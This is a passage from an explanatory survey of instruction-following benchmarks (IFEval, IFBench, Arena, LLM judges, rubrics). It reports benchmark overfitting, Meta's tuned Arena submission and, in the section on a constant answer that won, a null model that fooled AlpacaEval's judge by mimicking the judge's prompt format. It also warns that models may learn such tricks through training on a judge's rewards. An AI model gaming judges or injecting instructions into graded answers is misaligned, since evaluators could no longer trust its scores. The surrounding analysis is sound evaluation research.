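Some of the constraints came from people outside the team, who described what they had asked models to do. The researchers wrote others to test basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only those that a Python program could check. Many are hard, and some are rather contrived:

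- Keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.
- Make every fifth word French.
- Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet.
- Use a given keyword as both the second word and the second-to-last word.

The team attached one or two constraints to requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used conversations that WildChat's developers had held back from the public release, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. People then checked that each constraint suited its request, because a rule about code, for example, makes no sense for a summary.

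Most published IFBench scores are for these single-turn requests, not for the multi-turn version.

### Had models overfitted to IFEval?

Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning that the models had learned the test's particular contents rather than the skill it is supposed to measure. They based this on the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench, although such models scored high on IFEval.

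The gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because IFBench was meant to be difficult. A person would also find it much easier to avoid commas than to write 30 words in alphabetical order. Within IFBench, the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B had scores ranging from 45% on counting to 7% on constraints about individual words.

The way developers trained their models provides better evidence. Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4 340B describes making training examples from IFEval's list of constraints, and the Apertus developers did something similar. In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on a constraint with one range of numbers did worse when the same constraint used another range, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

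Further training also suggests that lack of practice was part of the problem. After reinforcement learning on IFTrain and IFEval constraints, the Tülu model's score rose from 7% to 48% on constraints about words and from 13% to 37% on constraints about sentences, although it had never trained on IFBench's constraint types. The model could learn much of what these constraints require, but IFEval had given developers little reason to teach it.

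### Small changes to a prompt

Dong and colleagues tested models on slightly changed prompts that kept IFEval's types of constraint. They first took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Many of Qwen3-8B's answers went from passing to failing after a change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610".

IFEval++ includes nine variations of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reword the prompt, three add a harmless extra constraint that the verifier ignores, and three change the constraint's value or the task. For example, "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". A language model wrote the variations, and another checked each one against the verifier's code to catch prompts that were impossible or that the verifier would score wrongly. In a trial, the second model caught 898 of 900 deliberately faulty prompts.

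A model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten prompts in it. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the groups. Qwen3-0.6B passed 58.0% of the original prompts and 22.2% of the groups.

These falls look alarming, but part of them is arithmetic. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time independently, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in certain groups. To separate the effect of changing a prompt from ordinary variation, Dong and colleagues also had four models answer each original prompt ten times, with random sampling:

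| Model | One attempt | Same prompt, all ten attempts | Ten related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

All four models did clearly worse on ten related prompts than on ten attempts at the same prompt, so the changes to the prompt matter. Rewording was the least harmful. GPT-5 passed 90.4% of the groups containing the original prompt and its three rewordings, compared with 86.5% of those containing the original and three prompts with an extra constraint. Extra constraints may make a prompt harder, so inconsistency may not explain all of this drop.

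IFEval++ also changes the ranking of models. Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval but 7th on the groups of ten.

Software can also use a verifier to improve the answers a user receives, by generating several and returning one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3 4B and 8B both scored higher on IFEval++ than Llama 3.3 70B did with one, and the benefit levelled off at about 12 attempts. The software in this experiment already had the right verifier for every prompt, but in ordinary use a language model would first have to work out what to check from the user's message.

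### How high are the scores now?

The best models have little room left to improve on IFEval. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 64 developer-reported scores, which average 84.4%. The highest is 95.0%, for the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B. Dong and colleagues reported a similar score of 95.9% for GPT-5, although they had corrected the faulty prompts first. The test can still show whether a small or newly trained model has learned the basics, but it is no longer much use for comparing the best models.

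IFBench scores have also risen quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranks Grok 4.3 first on its *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and the open-weight MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

Whether IFBench is saturated depends on how saturation is defined. In an interview published by Ai2 (2026) in May, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis said that most tests in the company's overall index saturate within about six months but that IFBench had not. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index as saturated because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. The company still runs the test on new models.

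Some of the leading models still had very different IFBench scores. In the May figures, Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while three recent Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of those three, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of the overall index, so the order of models on IFBench evidently differed from their order in general ability.

The top score has barely changed since May, when it was 82.9%. Jackson attributes the slow progress to developers concentrating on coding and tool use, which rarely improves precise instruction following. Some of the remaining prompts may also be faulty, as a few of IFEval's were.

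A high IFBench score also means less than it did in 2025, because the constraints and verifiers are public and developers can now train on the same 58 types. A model that scores 83% may be good at following unfamiliar constraints, or it may have been trained on these.

### How large a difference matters?

A test uses only a few hundred of the countless prompts it could have used, so part of every score is luck. For a model that passes a share p of n prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

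1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 90% on IFEval's 541 prompts has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. For a score of 50% on IFBench's 300 prompts, the margin is 5.7 points. For a given number of prompts, the margin is widest at a score of 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%.

The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because chance affects both. If the scores are independent, the margin for the difference is about 1.4 times the margin for a single score, or 3.6 points in the IFEval example and 8 points in the IFBench one. The 0.4 points between the first two models on the IFBench leaderboard are therefore too few to show which is better. The gain of up to 1.3 points on IFEval from Tülu 3's original reinforcement learning stage could easily be due to chance.

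Comparing two models' results prompt by prompt is more precise than comparing their total scores. Only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose that, out of 541 prompts, model A passes 30 that model B fails, and B passes 15 that A fails. A leads by 15 prompts, or 2.8 points. The margin of error for this paired comparison is 2.4 points, so the lead is probably real, but a reader with only the total scores would have to treat it as a tie.

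Running the test several times reduces the margin of error less than the number of answers implies. Five attempts at each of 300 prompts produce 1,500 answers, but using 1,500 in the formula would give a margin of 2.5 points for a score of 50%, which is too small. The extra attempts average out the randomness in the model's answers, but the test still has only 300 prompts. Those prompts also share 58 types of constraint, so the margin for constraints in general is probably wider than the formula gives.

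### Settings that change a score

Two published scores for the same model can differ even when both are correct. One reason is that each may use a different one of the four measures. According to Dong and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 report strict scores by prompt on IFEval. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies loose scores by prompt for IFBench.

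Thinking mode can raise or lower a model's score. More reasoning usually made models more consistent on IFEval++, particularly GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less consistent. The tester also has to remove the reasoning before scoring, or a comma in it could fail an answer that follows an instruction to avoid commas. Pipette's *IFBench*, a page on Liquid AI's benchmark dashboard, describes removing the reasoning.

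The token limit matters most for models that reason at length. If a model reaches the limit before it finishes, its answer may lack a required ending or be missing, and Pipette counts an empty answer as breaking every constraint. Artificial Analysis normally allows non-reasoning models 16,384 tokens and reasoning models as many as their developers permit.

The chat template can contain a default system message, and changing that message changes the results. Dong and colleagues tested six versions of the message on IFEval++. Giving the model a persona lowered its score by up to 8.2%, and the effect varied from model to model. A message that encouraged the model to follow instructions did not help.

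Sampling settings determine whether the model always picks the most likely token or sometimes picks others. Dong and colleagues always used the most likely token in their main tests. Artificial Analysis does the same for models that don't reason, but normally uses a temperature of 0.6 for those that do, and averages five attempts. Pipette uses a temperature of 0.6 for every model.

Finally, the tested model may differ from the one people run. Many users download a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and may answer differently. A score for the full-precision model is therefore only a rough guide to how a quantized version will behave. Pipette tests each published quantization separately.

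Testers can even use different prompts. Artificial Analysis uses 294 IFBench questions, while Pipette uses all 300. A fair comparison needs one tester to run both models with the same prompts and scoring rules, and with settings that suit each model.

### IFEval in other languages

Translating IFEval requires adapting some of its rules as well as translating its prompts. Many scripts have no capital letters, and a rule about the letter "q" makes little sense in Russian. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a Russian version that replaces letters like "q" with Cyrillic ones.

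Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to 14 Indian languages in *IndicIFEval*. They changed names and references to suit Indian users. They translated the keywords separately and inserted them into the prompts before translating the rest. If a constraint works only in English, such as a rule about capital letters, they told the model to respond in English. They also replaced the software that splits text into words and sentences. After these changes, 490 of the 541 prompts remained, and native speakers then discarded bad translations.

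Some constraints were still unnatural. Starting a response with a specified word can be ungrammatical in a language with a different word order. The researchers therefore wrote a second set of prompts from texts in each language. If a text had five sentences, a language model wrote a request that the text could answer and added a five-sentence limit, so someone writing naturally in that language had already met the constraint.

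On the 321 translated prompts that were valid in every language, all 22 models did better in English. The table shows the share of prompts passed, with loose scoring:

| Model | English | Average of 14 Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 76.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.9 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 38.2 |

Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B are nearly tied in English but 22 points apart in the other languages, so an English score is a poor guide to how well a model follows requests in those languages. Part of the gap may come from the test itself. Models were good at avoiding forbidden words but bad at including required ones, and in languages where words change their endings, a correct sentence may not contain the exact form the verifier checks for.

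A verifier can also pass an answer in the wrong language, which any user would notice. In *Got Compute, but No Data*, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) tested their model on a Finnish version of the benchmark. After training on English examples alone, the model met 31.4% of the constraints, although fewer than half of its answers were in Finnish. Adding about 400 Finnish examples raised the share of Finnish answers to 90%, but the score rose only to 32.7%. Most of the verifiers did not check the language. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) includes tests for 50 languages that record whether each answer must be in the target language and use a language-identification program to check.

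## How do people and language models judge open-ended answers?

A program that checks fixed rules can't judge whether an email sounds friendly, so some testers ask people to compare answers. Others use an LLM judge, which is much faster and cheaper but has its own biases.

### Voting on Arena

The best-known ranking of chat models comes from a website where people vote on answers without knowing which models wrote them. According to the site, it opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later changed its name to LMArena, and then to Arena in January 2026.

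On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Visitors can ask anything, so developers have no fixed list of questions to train on. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several vote filters. One removes conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's name, which accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025. Another removes votes from people whose choices look arbitrary.

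Since May 2026, the ranking has also included votes from people who came to chat with a single model. The site turns one in ten of these chats into a comparison between two randomly chosen models. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder than the usual ones, and more of them involve coding or following instructions.

Arena's visitors are not typical of the public. They lean toward software developers, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the site. A released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek but none that mentioned Chaucer.

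### From votes to ratings

A simple average of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use to turn two rewards into a probability. The usual scale for ratings is different:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. If A leads by 50 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.125), or 0.75, so A should win 1/1.75, or 57%, of the comparisons.

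| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The software chooses the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. This lets it compare models that voters have never compared directly. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70.4 points, so A leads C by about 141 points and should win 69% of the votes between them.

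That conclusion depends on all the models facing similar prompts. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at chess and tennis. Tom should then beat Ronald at chess, but nobody knows who would win at tennis. Arena's prompts change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and a model that Arena retired early keeps a rating based on the older mix of prompts.

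Ratings also have a margin of error. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. For a model that wins about half of 1,000 votes, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, or roughly 22 rating points. Many neighbouring models on the leaderboard differ by less than that.

### Adjusting for length and style

People may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. Arena can estimate how much this matters by adding a term to the formula:

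P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + w · d)

Here r_A and r_B are the ratings on the scale used for rewards, where a difference of 1 equals about 174 Arena points. The number d measures how the two answers differ in style, for example in length, and w is the effect of that difference on votes. The software estimates w and the ratings together from the votes. In practice there are several such terms, for length and for formatting such as headings and lists.

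Suppose two models would be equally popular if their answers were the same length, but model A always writes more, which adds 0.3 to the sum. A then wins σ(0.3), or 57%, of the votes. Leaving out the length term would give A a 52-point lead, while including it would give the two models equal ratings.

The same approach works for other biases. When Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats, it found that people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had been chatting with, so it added a term for each bias.

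Style adjustment can also remove credit a model deserves. Longer answers sometimes win because they contain more of what the user needed, and votes alone can't fully separate that from a preference for length. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to unadjusted ratings for its search leaderboard after finding that style affected votes on search answers differently.

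### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) notes that this rating belonged to an "experimental chat" version. According to The Decoder, the experimental version ranked second, or fifth after the adjustment for style. The downloadable version ranked 32nd.

The site's operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons to show what voters had liked. The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores on particular benchmarks. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", The Decoder reported.

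Voters genuinely liked the experimental version's answers, but anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its rating got a different model.

### Testing many versions in private

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published their study of 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several anonymous versions of a model at once and published a score only for the one they released. They counted 27 private versions tested by Meta and 10 by Google between January and March 2025, but none by academic labs.

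Choosing the highest of many ratings inflates the result even if every version is equally good, because each rating is partly luck and the highest one was probably raised by luck. If a developer tests 27 identical versions and each rating has a margin of error of 20 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

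LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the score gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. This is true, but a developer who picks the higher one benefits from that kind of error.

The size of the benefit is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. That estimate is plausible if the gain comes only from luck, since 3,000 votes give a much smaller margin of error than 1,000.

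Private testing also shows a developer which of several truly different versions Arena's visitors like best, and new votes don't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help developers find their best model. Users benefit too if their tastes match the voters'. But a developer who can test 27 versions gets much more of this help than one who tests a single version.

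### Who gets the data?

Developers that run their own models for Arena can also collect the prompts people send them. Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share of the data from the number of comparisons its models took part in:

| Models | Share of data |
|---|---|
| Proprietary | 61.4% |
| Open-weight (83 models) | 29.7% |
| Fully open (41 models) | 8.9% |

OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the total. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of its comparisons and that the study had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. But the study counts those models in its open-weight group, and its two open groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of these models.

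To test whether the data is useful, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on three mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. They evaluated the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o chose between each model's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

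| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

Training on Arena's prompts clearly improved performance on similar prompts but not general knowledge. LMArena correctly objects that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the experiment can't show how much a model's rating from human votes would rise. Still, Arena's prompts do repeat. Of those that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

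Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Eight of the study's 13 researchers worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere has models on the leaderboard. LMArena was defending the leaderboard as its own product.

### Arena's current rules

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many model versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has done neither. Its April 2026 rules let any developer test several unreleased versions, as capacity allows. Arena sends the results to the developer privately and removes the versions from the site.

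Arena has made other rules stricter. Since September 2025, it has labelled a score "preliminary" if the votes predate the model's release, and it removes the label once the model has enough new votes. This corrects for much of the luck in choosing the highest score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and gives more weight to comparisons involving models that appear less often.

A developer can still get a public score shortly before release, but it must confirm in writing that it will release the tested model. If the two models differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule addresses the central problem with Maverick, which was that the tested model differed from the released one.

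None of these changes fully answers Willison's objection that the original policy encouraged developers to submit dozens of versions and hide all but the best. He also pointed out that the hidden scores would help people judge how good each company was at building useful models.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can read two answers and choose between them in seconds, so a developer can use one to compare dozens of training runs without waiting for thousands of people to vote on each run.

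In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), from the group that built Chatbot Arena, tested how well language models judge open-ended answers. MT-Bench has 80 questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, each with a follow-up question. The judging model either compares two models' answers or scores a single answer from 1 to 10.

When both GPT-4 and a human expert preferred one answer to the other, they chose the same one 85% of the time. Two humans agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 therefore predicted a person's choice about as well as another person did, at least for these questions. This agreement doesn't show that the choices were correct, because people and GPT-4 can both favor confident or well-presented answers. In the experiments on imitating ChatGPT, both crowd workers and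 GPT-4 overrated the imitation models.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also found three biases. The first was favoring an answer because of its position. They showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. An early version of Claude did so 24% of the time, usually preferring whichever answer came first. The standard remedy is to ask twice, switching the order the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

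The second bias was toward longer answers. The researchers had GPT-4 reword the lists in 23 answers, then put the reworded items in front of the originals, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%.

The evidence for the third bias, a judge's preference for its own answers, was weaker. Compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher, and Claude gave its own a rate about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers had too little data to rule out other explanations, such as real differences in quality that people had missed. Later work has supported the concern. For example, a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models could recognise their own text and tended to favour it.

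### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval, another early test with an LLM judge, compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In the second version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline.

A model could raise its score simply by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, using a formula much like Arena's:

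P(judge prefers the model) = σ(a + b · tanh(Δ/s) + c · h)

- a is the overall difference in quality between the model and the baseline.
- Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference over all the prompts. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so a few extremely long answers can't dominate.
- b is the effect of length on the judge.
- h is the difficulty of the prompt, and c is how much the model's advantage depends on it.

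The software estimates these numbers from the judge's verdicts. It then sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for every prompt and averages the results. This gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

For example, suppose that on one prompt the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.2 and the length term is 0.6. The model's chance of winning is σ(0.4), or 60%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the model is no longer favoured to win.

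Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo to write either briefly or at length. That instruction alone moved its ordinary win rate between 23% and 64%, but moved its length-controlled win rate only between 42% and 52%. The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. It does not correct for any preference the judge may have for its own style, which matters here because the judge also wrote the baseline answers.

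### A constant answer that won

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a language model judge can fail badly. They built a "null model" that gives the same answer to every prompt, and it had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval.

An LLM judge reads one prompt that contains the user's request, the two answers and instructions for choosing between them. The constant answer won by imitating the layout of that prompt, so the judge treated part of the answer as instructions. The researchers also searched automatically for an opening string that made the trick work more often, without using AlpacaEval's own test questions.

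This was a deliberate attack that anyone reading the answers would notice immediately. It shows that a high win rate, even after correcting for length, doesn't guarantee that the answers are about the requests, but it isn't evidence that ordinary high scores on AlpacaEval are fake. Milder tricks are also a concern for developers who use a judge's verdicts as a reward, because a model may learn them in training without anyone intending it.

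### Grading with a rubric

A judge who is asked only which answer is better has to decide what matters. Someone writing a rubric decides this in advance by breaking the request into yes-or-no criteria. For example, a user might write, "Write a friendly email telling a new colleague how to book a meeting room. Mention the two-hour limit, and don't assume they know the building."

Suppose the model answers: "Hi Sam, welcome aboard! To book a room, open the calendar, choose a time and click 'Add room'. I'd go for the one by the old canteen. See you Monday!"

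| Criterion | Met? |
|---|---|
| Is it an email to a new colleague? | Yes |
| Does it explain how to book a meeting room? | Yes |
| Does it mention the two-hour limit? | No |
| Is the tone friendly? | Yes |
| Does it avoid assuming that the reader knows the building? | No |

The answer meets three of the five criteria. As with IFEval, a tester can score it 60% or fail it for not meeting all five. Either way, the rubric, unlike a vote, shows which criteria the answer missed.

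Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) used this approach in InFoBench, which has 500 requests with an average of 4.5 criteria each. The criteria can cover an answer's content as well as its style. A model's score is the share of all criteria that its answers meet, so a request with nine criteria counts three times as much as one with three.

AdvancedIF (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is larger and closer to how people use chat models. It has 1,645 prompts, with 6 to 10 criteria each on average. People wrote both the prompts and the criteria, and an LLM judge checks the responses. Some prompts are single complex requests, some are conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and some have standing instructions in the system turn.

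Writing rubrics takes a lot of expert work, which limits the size of tests that use them. A rubric also covers only what its author thought of. If Sam's office no longer used the calendar for bookings, the email could meet all five criteria and still be useless.

### Does it matter which model is the judge?

Breaking a request into small questions makes the judge's job easier, but judges still disagree. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters by having Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B judge the same answers from 14 models. Their test includes 1,471 tasks with rubrics, based on prompts from AdvancedIF.

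Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 percentage points, with an average of 7.1. Claude was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. But all three judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.97 between their rankings.

The judges rarely disagreed about a single criterion, but small differences can produce these large shifts because a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have about seven on average. If a judge passes each criterion independently 95% of the time, it will pass a seven-criterion task about 70% of the time. At 96% per criterion, it will pass the task about 75% of the time.

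The judges agreed on 94 to 96% of individual criteria, but that is less impressive than it sounds. Most answers meet most criteria, so two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each pass 93% of criteria, they would agree 87% of the time by chance (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07). Observed agreement of 95% then gives a kappa of about 0.62. The actual kappas were between 0.53 and 0.64, which people usually call moderate agreement.

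A rubric score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge, and scores from different judges aren't comparable. Comparing scores from the same judge is much safer. However, stable rankings don't prove that the judges are right, because all three could make the same mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 also helped create these tasks, and Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that it had solved at least once. That may have favoured it in the ranking, whichever model was the judge.

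### Do the judges agree with people?

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) directly compared an LLM judge with people. Its test, LIFT-Bench, asks a model to write a document with different requirements for each section. The judge, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, reads one section at a time and scores it from 1 to 5 on how well it meets a single criterion. A score of 4 or 5 counts as a pass.

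People checked 305 of these cases:

| | Judge passed it | Judge failed it |
|---|---|---|
| People said the criterion was met | 221 | 6 |
| People said it was not met | 45 | 33 |

The judge agreed with people in 254 cases, or 83%. But a judge that passed everything would have scored 74%, because most of the answers were good. Goldstein and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is calculated separately for passes and failures:

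F1 = 2 × correct verdicts / (2 × correct verdicts + wrong verdicts of both kinds)

For passes, this is 442/(442 + 51), or 0.90. For failures, it is 66/(66 + 51), or 0.56. The average is 0.73. A judge that passed everything would average 0.43.

The judge rarely rejected a good answer, but it accepted 45 of the 78 bad ones. Scores from such a judge will tend to be too high, and a model trained on its verdicts would often be rewarded for bad answers. The sample was not random, so these rates may differ somewhat over the whole test.

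Showing the judge less text helped more than anything else Goldstein and colleagues tried. When Gemma had to read the original request and the whole document to check one criterion, it passed 292 of 305 cases and its average F1 fell to 0.54. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller judge, did better when it saw only the relevant passage. Judges apparently have more trouble finding the right part of a long document than deciding whether it meets the criterion.

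Changing the wording of the judge's prompt hardly mattered. Goldstein and colleagues think further training would improve the judge more, and they suggest adjusting the pass mark to match people's verdicts as an easier first step.

Training often requires a judge to rank several answers, which is harder than deciding whether one answer passes. Online DPO, for example, needs the best and worst answers in each group. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability. For each request, it includes several answers and labels showing which answer in every pair followed the instructions better. With four answers, there are six pairs, and a judge has to put all four answers in a consistent order.

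They found significant deficiencies in current judges, which fits QwQ's poor results on soft constraints in the VerIF experiments. Results on their test also predicted performance on later tasks better than results on existing tests of judges did.

### Which method suits which question?

Votes are best for finding which model people like overall. Nobody has to define a good answer in advance, so votes can reflect qualities that are difficult to put in a rubric, such as wit or good judgement. A company choosing a general chatbot for the public should consider votes, ideally after adjusting for style and looking at prompts similar to its customers'.

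Votes are much less useful when a request has definite requirements. Many people would prefer the cheerful email to Sam over a stiff one that mentioned the two-hour limit, especially if they didn't check the emails against the request. The stiff email would score higher on a rubric, and whoever has to enforce the limit would prefer it too.

Comparisons by an LLM judge are most useful to a developer choosing between versions of the same model, because the judge's biases affect both versions in roughly the same way unless one writes longer answers. For a published rubric score, the tester should name the judge, show it only the relevant text and have people check a sample of its verdicts. The sample should include plenty of passes, since most of Gemma's mistakes were answers it wrongly passed.

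## Which requests do models still fail to follow?

The best models pass about 95% of IFEval's prompts, but many real requests are harder. A user may set several conditions at once, add more later in the conversation, or ask for something rare in the training examples. Newer tests try to measure these difficulties separately.

### Several constraints at once

ComplexIF, from November 2026, includes constraints that a user sets at different points in a conversation. In one task, the user asks for a poem with certain words in quotation marks, each followed by an explanation outside the quotes. Two messages later, the user adds that each new sentence must start with the word that ended the previous one. The final message only asks for a more elegant revision, but both rules still apply. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the first rule but failed the task because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began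 the next with "Sea-light".

Xu and colleagues made 1,245 tasks with constraints that a program can check:

1. A language model took requests from three existing tests and removed every rule about the form of the answer, leaving only the task.
2. A language model playing the user planned a conversation of 4 to 10 messages about it.
3. Software chose one to three of IFBench's constraints, and a language model worked them into the user's messages. A program discarded the task if this changed a number or a quoted phrase.
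4. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 played the assistant and wrote up to eight versions of the final answer. The task stayed in the test only if at least one version met every constraint.

The model being tested receives the whole conversation, including the assistant's earlier replies, and writes only the final answer. The table shows how often that answer met every constraint, for five of the 14 models.

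| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 48.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6 | 20.8 | 12.1 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 25.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best but failed more than half of the tasks. Most models passed about a third as often with three constraints as with one, while the two Gemini models passed about half as often.

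Models fully satisfy requests with several constraints less often, in large part because each constraint is another chance to fail. In tasks with three constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 met 42.3% of the individual constraints but met all three in only 15.3% of tasks. This is higher than the 8% expected if its successes were independent, because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

The average success rate for individual constraints stayed between 33% and 40% regardless of how many a task had, so Xu and colleagues conclude that adding constraints doesn't make each one harder to meet. Their filter may hide some of the added difficulty. They kept a task with three constraints only if a strong model met all three in one answer, which probably removed many of the hardest constraints and the ones that interfere with each other. In fact, models met constraints slightly more often in pairs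 than alone.

Many of the constraints are difficult even on their own. Models met only about 20% of the constraints on sentences and just over half of those on format. The hardest is to write a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models never managed it in 369 attempts, and the two Gemini models succeeded in 6 of 62 attempts.

Models did much better on ComplexIF's other 1,471 tasks, which use rubrics for things like tone and persona. They met 90.6% of the criteria, but an answer had to meet about seven on average. The share of tasks passed fell from 76% for tasks with one to three criteria to 28% for those with 15 or more.

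One of these tasks gives the model a standing instruction to state that its knowledge of social media trends ends in early 2023. Several messages later, the user asks what is popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful tone and emoji that the system turn required, but it presented its advice as up to date.

### Do the tasks favour the models that helped build them?

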